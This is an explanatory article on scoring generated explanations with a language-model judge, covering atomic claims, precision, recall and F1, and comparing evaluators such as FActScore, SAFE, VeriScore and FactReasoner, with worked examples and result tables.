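# Scoring generated explanations with a language-model judge: atomic claims, precision and recall, and the judge's biases

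## How an explanation is split, checked and scored

AI systems now explain in ordinary prose why a lender turned down an application, how a racing team timed its pit stops, or what a part of a neural network responds to. Researchers usually evaluate such an explanation by comparing it with a text they already trust, such as a log of what happened or an expert's description. A large language model can make this comparison by answering questions about the two texts, which costs far less than paying people to do it.

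A language model, called the judge model or judge, compares the explanation being tested (the prediction) with a trusted text (the reference). The method splits each text into atomic claims, which are short sentences that each state one piece of information and that a reader can check without the surrounding text. The judge checks each claim separately, and the results give two main scores. Precision is the share of the prediction's claims that follow from the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that follow from the prediction.

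### Why counting shared words fails

Two people can explain the same event correctly with hardly a phrase in common. This is a problem for the older automatic metrics BLEU (from machine translation) and ROUGE (from summarisation), which count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) uses a short reference summary of the Apollo 11 mission to show how ROUGE can favor a factually wrong answer. One answer keeps the reference's phrasing but puts the landing on Mars. Another gets the facts right in different words, such as "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". The Mars answer would get the higher ROUGE score because most of its word sequences also occur in the reference.

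Small tests support this. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) ran several metrics on 60 pairs of user stories, one-line descriptions of what someone wants from a piece of software. Paraphrases that changed about half the words averaged 65 on BLEU, and pairs with different meanings averaged 56. On ROUGE they averaged 55 and 50. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, separated the two groups better with one underlying model (85 against 60), but with two others it still scored pairs with different meanings at 81 and 84.

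The best evidence on explanations in particular is older. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) had people rate 3,566 generated explanations of answers to questions about images, then correlated the ratings with ten automatic metrics. The best correlation was 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. On the dataset with the most speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. Kayser and colleagues suggest this is because more speculative explanations can be given in more ways.

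Length also affects scores based on word counts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) scored captions from 14 image-describing models in two ways. One measured the share of a caption's content words that appear in human captions, and the other used a judge that split each caption into claims. The two rankings of the models had practically no correlation (−0.018). Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest word precision (0.313) and the highest claim precision (0.879). Its captions are about 5,200 characters long and include planning notes such as "Identify the main subject", whose unmatched words lower the word score. They are seven times as long as another model's captions but contain only 1.35 times as many claims.

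### From summaries to claims

People who evaluate summaries faced this problem more than twenty years ago. Assessors at the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation exercise for summarisation systems, compared each summary with a single human-written one. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, objected that no single best summary exists. Under the conference's scheme, some human-written summaries scored 0.1, while some machine-written ones reached 0.5.

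The pyramid method starts from several human summaries of the same documents. Annotators mark the content units, none bigger than a clause, that recur across the summaries, even in different words. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries it appears in. In a set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appears in all four, so it has weight 4. The year of the indictment, 1991, appears in three, so it has weight 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. If two units have weight 4 and four have weight 3, the best possible four-unit summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with units of weight 4, 3, 1 and 1 therefore scores 9/14, or 0.64.

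People did all of this by hand. Automating it drew on research into textual entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. The *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US standards institute NIST, combined the two approaches. The organisers used pyramid content units as the statements, and competing systems had to find the sentences in news articles that entail them. In *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021), a trained entailment model checked whether each unit was present, though people still wrote the units. Language models later did the splitting too. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, liken their atomic facts to pyramid units, and *RAGChecker* (2024) pairs a claim extractor with an entailment checker. The pyramid's weights were mostly dropped, and in the basic procedure every claim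 counts the same.

### The procedure

1. Split the prediction into atomic claims.
2. For each of these claims, ask the judge whether the reference implies it.
3. Split the reference into atomic claims.
4. For each of these, ask the judge whether the prediction implies it.
5. Compute three numbers:

P (precision) = prediction claims that the reference implies / all prediction claims

R (recall) = reference claims that the prediction implies / all reference claims

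F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two, so a cautious text can have excellent precision, be nearly useless, and get a low F1. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both for 20 language models, which they asked to state what they knew about people, places and other subjects. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7% and a recall of 8.9%. The ordinary average of those is 0.46, but its F1 is 0.16, which put it near the bottom of the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash, with a precision of 39.3% and a recall of 34.9%, had an F1 of 0.37 and shared the top tier.

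Both the splitting and the judging sometimes go wrong. Giordano and Razniewski found that their judge's verdicts matched human ones on 83% of a sample of 200 statements. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, had a person and the RAGChecker software independently split the same conclusions into claims. 95% of the software's claims matched one of the person's, and the software found 86% of the person's claims.

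### A worked example

Suppose researchers know why a model behaves as it does. Their reference explanation contains four claims: the model refuses medical questions; its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of refusals; those examples mention drug doses; and the model refuses these questions only in English. Another system, which has not seen the reference, generates an explanation that also contains four claims: the model refuses medical questions; it does so in every language; fine-tuning is the cause; and the model apologises before refusing.

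| Claim | Compared with | Inferable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses medical questions | Reference | Yes | The reference has the same claim |
| It does so in every language | Reference | No | Conflicts with "only in English" |
| Fine-tuning is the cause | Reference | Yes | Follows from the fine-tuning on refusals |
| It apologises first | Reference | No | No mention of apologies |
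| The model refuses medical questions | Prediction | Yes | The prediction has the same claim |
| Its developers fine-tuned it on refusals | Prediction | No | "Fine-tuning" leaves the training examples open |
| Those refusals mention drug doses | Prediction | No | No mention of doses |
| The effect appears only in English | Prediction | No | Conflicts with "in every language" |

Precision is 2/4, recall is 1/4, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

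The fine-tuning claims pass the check in only one direction. A reader who accepts that developers trained the model on refusals, and that the refusing is an "effect", will accept that fine-tuning is the cause. But a reader who knows only that fine-tuning is the cause cannot tell what the training examples contained, which might have been legal disclaimers or medical textbooks with a bad label. This overlap between the texts therefore adds one to the count for precision and nothing to the count for recall. In search-engine evaluation, precision and recall share a numerator, the number of relevant documents found. Here the numerators can differ, so recall needs a second round of questions.

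A specific statement typically entails a more general one, but not the reverse. NIST's annotators ruled that a sentence about the Airbus A380's successful second flight entails that the plane made its maiden flight. They ruled that "ice is thinning" on a peninsula does not entail that ice shelves are thinning. Generated text tends to err by adding detail, as in the second example. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used a judge to check sustainability statements about hotels and instant coffee against verified facts. The judge flagged six explanations (0.8%), all of which had made a verified fact more specific, for example by changing "recyclable packaging" to packaging that "will be recycled".

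The scores depend on how strict the judge is. The reference in the example never names a cause outright, so a strict judge could reject "fine-tuning is the cause". Changing that one verdict out of eight would lower precision to 1/4 and F1 to 0.25. Under NIST's more lenient definition, a text T entails a statement H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The judge may use background knowledge to make the inference, but the statement can't rest on background knowledge alone. This condition matters more for language models than it did for earlier software, because they contain so much background knowledge. A judge breaks it by accepting "it apologises first" only because chatbots usually apologise.

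### Which claims belong in the denominator

The two failed claims in the prediction failed for different reasons, and many systems record the reason. A claim is supported if the reference implies it, contradicted if the reference conflicts with it, and unsupported if the reference does neither. The older names for these labels are entailed, contradictory and neutral. The example has two supported claims, one contradicted claim and one unsupported claim.

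Some researchers leave unsupported claims out of the calculation because the reference cannot be used to tell whether they are true. In the example, this raises precision from 2/4 to 2/3 and F1 from 0.33 to 0.36, although the prediction is the same. A reported precision therefore means little unless the reader knows which claims the denominator includes.

Papers differ in which claims they include in the denominator. Giordano and Razniewski divide by all claims, as does Santillana (2026) in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*. The judge in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* drops claims about matters that captions do not normally settle, such as mood or the photographer's intent, but counts an object as an error if no human caption mentions it and it ought to be visible. The paper labels such errors "unsupported", a term it also uses for outright contradictions, so readers have to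 check its definition. Dropping claims also makes the comparison with word counting harder to interpret, because some of Qwen3.5-4B's rise from 0.313 to 0.879 may come from the smaller denominator and not from the switch to claims.

The case for dropping unsupported claims is that references are incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski, who built theirs from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject, estimated that 20 pages hold only 55% of the information in 50 pages. Many true claims will have no support in such a reference, and dividing by the total number of claims counts them as mistakes.

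However, dropping unsupported claims means that padding an explanation with them doesn't lower its score. If ten unsupported claims are added to the example, precision over all claims falls to 2/14, or 0.14, while precision without the unsupported claims stays at 2/3. Dropping them also makes the score depend on whether the judge can tell a contradicted claim from an unsupported one. If the judge labels "it does so in every language" as unsupported, that claim is dropped too and precision becomes 2/2, a perfect score for a text with a plain error. Precision over all claims would still be 2/4.

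This confusion does happen. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) tested an automatic checker, RefChecker, on 838 legal claims that an expert had validated. Its F1 score for identifying contradicted claims was 4.4% on questions about European data protection law and 28.1% on a second set about civil law. This is only one checker on difficult material, and other judges may do much better. Still, it is safer to divide by all claims and report the three counts beside the result, so that readers can calculate the other version.

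### One text or two, claims or the whole

The procedure above is pointwise judging, in which the judge assesses one prediction at a time. In pairwise judging, it compares two predictions and picks the better one. Pairwise judging is useful for comparing systems but does not record the size of the difference, so explanations with F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.05 would both lose to the one in the example. It can also introduce position bias, a preference that depends on the order of the two texts. Judges can be biased towards longer text or text they generated themselves.

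A separate choice is whether to judge each claim or to judge holistically, with one verdict on the whole text. The example took eight verdicts and two rounds of splitting, while a holistic judge needs only one question. A holistic judge can also treat a wrong statement about languages as worse than a stray remark about apologies, whereas a plain count of claims weights them equally. But a single mark out of five doesn't show which claim was wrong.

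Splitting does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, either. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) tested four entailment models on whole sentences and on the same sentences split into claims. It counted a split sentence as entailed only if all its claims were entailed, and as contradicted if any claim was. All four models did slightly worse on the split sentences (91.65% against 92.38% for the best model). Under that rule, the prediction in the worked example is contradicted, the same verdict as for a text that gets everything wrong. Splitting is useful because it allows partial credit, which the rule discards.

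Judges that rate an explanation as a whole can do much better when the question is specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges each rated 2,800 explanations of denied requests from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. An explanation counted as valid if changing exactly the facts it named would have got the request allowed. The ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same prompt also asked whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, still with a single rating for the whole text, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, a weakness that was found only by checking every explanation exactly. A good part of the benefit of claim-level judging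 may therefore come from asking narrow questions, which also works with a single overall rating if someone thinks of the right question.

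## FActScore and SAFE: measuring precision in long answers

There is usually no expert-written answer to compare with a chatbot's reply about a person or historical event. FActScore, released in 2023, uses Wikipedia as the reference instead and measures only precision. SAFE, released in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds a proxy for recall. Most later evaluators of long answers build on these two.

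### FActScore: biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues gave language models the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, and measured how much of each biography Wikipedia supports. They chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements that a reader can look up, and Wikipedia covers people well. The 183 people range from famous to very obscure.

FActScore splits each biography into atomic facts, its term for atomic claims. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

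A biography's score is its precision, the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Within a biography, every fact has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong profession.

The definition also assumes that Wikipedia contains no contradictions and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a given fact. As with any incomplete reference, a true fact that Wikipedia lacks counts as an error. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three.

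People did the first round of scoring. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and one group of freelancers corrected the splits. Another group, who had listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test, labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. They covered about 505 biographies from three systems, at $4 each. Two people labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of them for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable facts, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced a single music video, "was a producer".

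| System (all figures in %) | FActScore | Facts supported | Facts not supported | Facts irrelevant | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

These numbers are out of date. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured a precision of 90% to 95% for GPT-4o on the same 183 names, though with a different evaluator that could also search the web. The table is still useful for understanding the formula, which counts irrelevant facts in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would be about 85%.

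The average also skips every prompt that a model declines, which helps a model that declines the hard ones. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, so declining to write about obscure people can raise a model's average. If a refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0 and InstructGPT 42.3, and the gap between them would halve. But then "I don't know" would score the same as an entirely false biography.

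Precision can depend heavily on whether answers with no claims count as zero or are left out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same Llama model trained with five methods meant to make it more accurate. One method, FAITH, produced answers so short that many contained no claims. On general factual questions, its precision was 0.101 when these answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

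### Replacing the annotators

Scoring a biography by hand costs $4, which few developers would pay for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated the process. InstructGPT splits each biography into facts. For each fact, a program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a judge model labels the fact true or false. One variant adds a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how likely that word is, given the Wikipedia text. In this variant, a fact must pass both tests to count as true.

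Min and colleagues report that their estimates of a model's FActScore fall within 2% of the human score. The best estimates were off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 0.1 for PerplexityAI, but no single estimator did this well on all three. The estimator that came closest for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, a small LLaMA judge with the hidden-word test, was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. Someone scoring a new model can't tell beforehand which estimator to trust, so Min and colleagues advise running two of them. The two estimators' scores correlated at 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, which makes rankings safer to rely on than the scores themselves.

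A judge can estimate the overall score closely and still misjudge many facts, because wrongly accepted facts cancel out wrongly rejected ones. On InstructGPT's biographies, ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, with an F1 of 87.5% for catching unsupported ones, against 83.2% for LLaMA with the hidden-word test. But its estimate of the overall score was off by 5.1 points, against LLaMA's 1.4, because most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected. When it got no passages and relied on memory, it gave InstructGPT 82.1% instead of 42.5%.

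The automatic version also showed the main gap in FActScore, which gives no credit for including more facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 facts and ChatGPT's averaged 37. Min and colleagues left recall to later work and recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts with the score in the meantime.

### SAFE: searching the web for each claim

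Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, using FActScore's prompt almost unchanged.
2. It rewrites each fact so that the fact makes sense alone.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
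4. For each remaining fact it writes a Google query and reads the results, five times over by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

The rewriting is necessary because "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is useless as a search query unless it names the film. FActScore could skip this step because it looked at only one page, but a single page can omit true facts. Zhao and colleagues point out that a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty may correctly state that Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counts this as an error because it appears on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's.

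SAFE's relevance check is controversial. It is meant to remove irrelevant claims, such as one about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts and found that it discarded 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. Zhao and colleagues dropped the check from their own evaluator because they never saw a completely irrelevant statement.

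Amatya and colleagues found that about two fifths of the long answers from their Llama models contained claims that were true but off topic. Filtering these out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual questions. But their filter had the same weakness as SAFE's, and human annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals. So irrelevant claims inflate precision, but none of these studies had a reliable way to remove them.

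### Was SAFE better than people?

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported that SAFE matched human verdicts on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as human checking. Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of AI hype, replied that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

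Neither description fits the comparison very well. Song and colleagues note that SAFE was tested only on FActScore's biographies, so the human verdicts came from Min and colleagues' freelancers. The freelancers had passed a test, but they had to judge each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Whenever a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, the two would disagree and SAFE would be right. VentureBeat leaves out who settled the 100 disagreements, and the 76% depends heavily on whether that person stuck to Wikipedia.

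Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict counted as correct. SAFE agreed with it 84% of the time and FActScore 70%, which clearly favors searching the web. But SAFE's 84% is well below the figure of about 93% (72 + 0.76 × 28) that the original results would imply if SAFE and the freelancers were both right wherever they agreed.

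SAFE's extra accuracy takes more time and money. Without parallel processing, it took 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer, compared with 40 seconds and 2 cents for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues' own evaluator tries Wikipedia first and makes a single web search for whatever Wikipedia doesn't support. It reached 89% in 7 minutes for 7 cents. Zhao and colleagues suspect that SAFE's repeated searches mostly return duplicates and noise.

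### F1@K: recall without a reference

SAFE's other contribution was a formula. Recall normally requires a list of the claims that a good answer should contain, and for a request like "tell me about the Eiffel Tower" nobody can write a complete one. Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number, K, which is how many supported facts the user wants. With S supported claims out of N in total:

P = S / N

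R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another contains 40 claims, 24 of them supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 20 | F1@20 | Recall, K = 8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Long | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

With K at 20 the long answer wins, and with K at 8 the short one does. Nothing about the answers has changed.

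The formula does stop a model from scoring well by writing very little. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used K = 128 to compare ways of generating text on LongFact, a set of prompts published with SAFE. One method raised a Llama 3 model's precision from 90.0 to 92.5 but lowered its recall from 70.7 to 47.3, so its F1@128 fell from 78.8 to 60.2.

F1@K does not measure whether an answer left out something important. Its recall term reuses the precision count, S, so any K true facts earn full recall, even if they are all trivia. A biography of a head of state could earn full recall without mentioning the office. Checking for particular omissions requires a written reference, which a later section covers. When the expected claims are known, K can at least be set to their number, as in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), where the task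 is to write a text that includes every claim on a given list.

Everywhere else, the choice of K is a judgement call. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. Reporting that number seems sensible, at least alongside a score that uses K, since readers can then apply their own K.

### VeriScore: only claims that someone could check

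SAFE still checks everything in a text. If a chatbot writes that a plant pigment is like a superhero's cape, SAFE extracts that as a fact, finds no support and lowers the score. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. VeriScore leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. In GPT-4's answers, it found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

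VeriScore also changes how the claims are written. It gives the extracting model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so the model can fill in names as it extracts claims, and it drops SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps. It uses each claim as a search query, and a judge reads up to ten results. Claims no longer have to be as short as possible, because some statements lose their meaning when split. For example, "Chuck Norris's victory in the 1968 championships solidified his reputation" doesn't follow from the claims that he won and that he had a reputation.

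Three annotators compared the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the question favored VeriScore, since the annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and SAFE ran without its relevance check. The comparison is good evidence that VeriScore does what its designers wanted, but it doesn't show whether the final scores are more accurate.

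VeriScore's verdicts are harder to trust than the claims it extracts. When people checked 320 extracted claims against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a low score may mean that the answer contains made-up claims or that Google's short snippets didn't cover the subject.

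Amatya and colleagues tested how much the choice of source matters by checking the same biography claims against Wikipedia articles instead of web results. Precision dropped by about twenty points for every model that answered at length, and the models' ranking changed. In a separate audit of 300 claims, VeriScore matched the consensus of two annotators 84% of the time. Where both annotators agreed, its verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

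VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce on a set of prompts, such as 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. This avoids picking a number by hand, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of compared models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. In 2024, GPT-4o ranked first of 16 models with an average of 66.5 out of 100, but that figure is now dated, as are the FActScores from 2023.

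### FactReasoner: weighing all the evidence together

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore each check one claim at a time against the evidence retrieved for it. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the claims and retrieved passages in one probability calculation. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage with 0.99. A language model estimates how strongly each passage implies or contradicts each claim, and an inference algorithm then computes each claim's probability given everything else. Claims with a final probability above 0.5 count as supported.

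In the paper's example, one passage implies a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages were certainly true, the weight for the claim would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight against it 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability would then be 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. Allowing a 1% chance that each passage is false raises it to 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59 and the claim counts as supported, even though the third passage has no direct bearing on it.

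Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. Every evaluator received the same claims and passages, so the test compares only the judging. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. "Error" is the average distance between a biography's estimated and true precision, and F1 measures the individual verdicts.

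| Evaluator | Error, Wikipedia | F1, Wikipedia | Error, Google | F1, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| VeriScore | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

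With Wikipedia as evidence, the gain is large, and it came from letting each claim draw on passages retrieved for other claims. Comparing passages with one another, as in the worked example, added nothing, because most of the related passages repeated each other. A simpler evaluator could presumably get the same gain by pooling its evidence.

With Google results, the advantage in F1 almost vanishes, and the full version has a larger error than the competing methods. Marinescu and colleagues attribute this to noisier passages. The labels may also be partly responsible, because they are based on what Wikipedia supports, so an evaluator is penalized for finding good evidence elsewhere on the web.

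### How the evaluators compare now

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this family of evaluators on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers that people had annotated, and found that they all did poorly. It used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones, so that an evaluator couldn't score well by accepting nearly everything when most claims are true.

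| Evaluator | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9 |

FActScore, the oldest, did slightly better than its two successors. SAFE made the most searches, about 107 per answer on average across this benchmark and another, and accepted nearly two thirds of the unsupported claims. This is hard to reconcile with its 14-point lead over FActScore in Zhao and colleagues' test. Part of the explanation may be that plain agreement, unlike macro-F1, rewards a lenient evaluator. VeriScore's results conflict too. It accepted half of the unsupported claims here but erred mostly by rejecting good ones in Amatya and colleagues' audit. Evidently, an evaluator's accuracy on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

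EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' system, is a small model trained to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low and reuse what it finds. It averaged about three searches per answer. Claude Opus 4.8 came close without searching, relying on what it had learned in training. That can work for public facts about people and places, but a judge still needs a written reference to check an explanation of why a particular system behaved as it did, because its training didn't include the record of that behavior.

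## How the way of splitting changes the score

The sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be treated as one claim or, as Gunjal and Durrett (2024) note in *Molecular Facts*, split into three: that she was a medallist, that this was at the European Athletics Championships, and that it was in 1986. If only the year is wrong, the sentence has a precision of 2/3 as three claims but 0 as one, because the false year makes the whole claim false.

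Some splitters add one detail at a time, so later claims repeat earlier ones, including their mistakes. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core statement from its qualifiers, such as dates and conditions, and scores each part.

| Way of splitting | Precision if only the year is wrong | Precision if only the championships are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Three separate claims | 2/3 | 2/3 |
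| Medallist; medallist at the championships; full sentence | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Medallist at the championships, with the year as a qualifier | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Finer splitting also gives a sentence more weight in the total. Suppose the rest of the biography has nine claims, five of them supported, and the medallist sentence is entirely correct. Precision is 6/10 (0.60) if the sentence counts as one claim and 8/12 (0.67) if it is split into three.

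There may be no single correct way to split a text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that atomicity has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" obviously contains two claims, but a splitter could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". People and models also stop at different points. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT extracted more in 48 of those 66.

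### Six splitters on the same biographies

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the splitting method changes the score. They took the biographies of 500 people that Min and colleagues had generated with 12 language models and released, and split them into claims in six ways. The same FActScore judge then checked all the claims against Wikipedia.

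Four of the splitters are prompts with worked examples. One comes from FActScore, two come from other research groups, and Wanner and colleagues wrote the fourth. The examples in Wanner and colleagues' prompt follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. A fifth splitter adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. The sixth, PredPatt, extracts claims from the grammar alone and uses a language model only to tidy the wording.

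| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports (%) | FActScore (%), average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1 | 33.0 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9 | 33.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2 | 35.3 |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 97.2 | 34.9 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0 | 24.1 |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 96.0 | 33.0 |

The finest splitter produces more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, yet both give an average score of 33.0%. Excluding PredPatt, the average scores span only 2.3 points. Finer splitting does not consistently raise or lower the score, at least on these biographies.

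PredPatt's low score is largely due to its own splitting errors. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia is unlikely to support either claim, and FActScore counts unsupported claims against the model that wrote the biography. PredPatt was also the only splitter with which GPT-4 scored lower (35.6%) than ChatGPT (36.8%).

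The worked examples in a prompt affected the number of claims more than its instruction did, so a paper that publishes only the instruction leaves out the more important part. The FActScore and Chen prompts use the same examples with different instructions and produced almost the same number of claims. The Russell-style prompt splits the same example sentences more finely and produced about ten more claims per biography.

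### Judging the splitter itself

Wanner and colleagues also proposed DecompScore, a measure of splitting quality. A judge checks each claim against the sentence it came from, and DecompScore is the average number of supported claims per text. Their own splitter came first with 42.3, the FActScore and Chen prompts got about 32, and WiCE came last with 20.0. That is not very surprising, since the measure favors splitters that produce many claims and they designed theirs to do so.

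Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could get a high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same fact over and over. Huang uses three measures instead:

Completeness = probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text

Correctness = claims that the original text supports / all claims

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

In the last formula, C is a group of claims that overlap in meaning, and P(C) is the fraction of all claims that belong to that group. Four distinct claims have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim have an entropy of 0. A splitter that returns the sentence unchanged scores well on completeness and correctness but has an entropy of 0. The correctness score shows when a splitter has fixed a mistake in the original text. If a biography gives the wrong birth date and the splitter writes the right one, the biography gets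 credit for a fact it got wrong.

The formulas are sensible, but the model that applies them may generalize poorly. Huang trained it on synthetic examples, and it was right on 99% of similar test cases. On MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset, it was right on 72%, while four off-the-shelf models were right on 81% to 94%. Entropy still rises with the number of distinct claims, so it can't be used to decide when to stop splitting.

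Metropolitansky and Larson evaluate whether claims follow from the text, cover its checkable content, and keep the necessary context. They do not evaluate atomicity. Their splitter, Claimify, removes uncheckable material and then resolves ambiguities before splitting the text into claims. They compared it with three other splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of the three, DnD, splits a sentence and adds context in a single prompt.

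| Splitter | Claims | Claims that follow from the text (%) | Checkable content covered (%) | Uncheckable content left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 |

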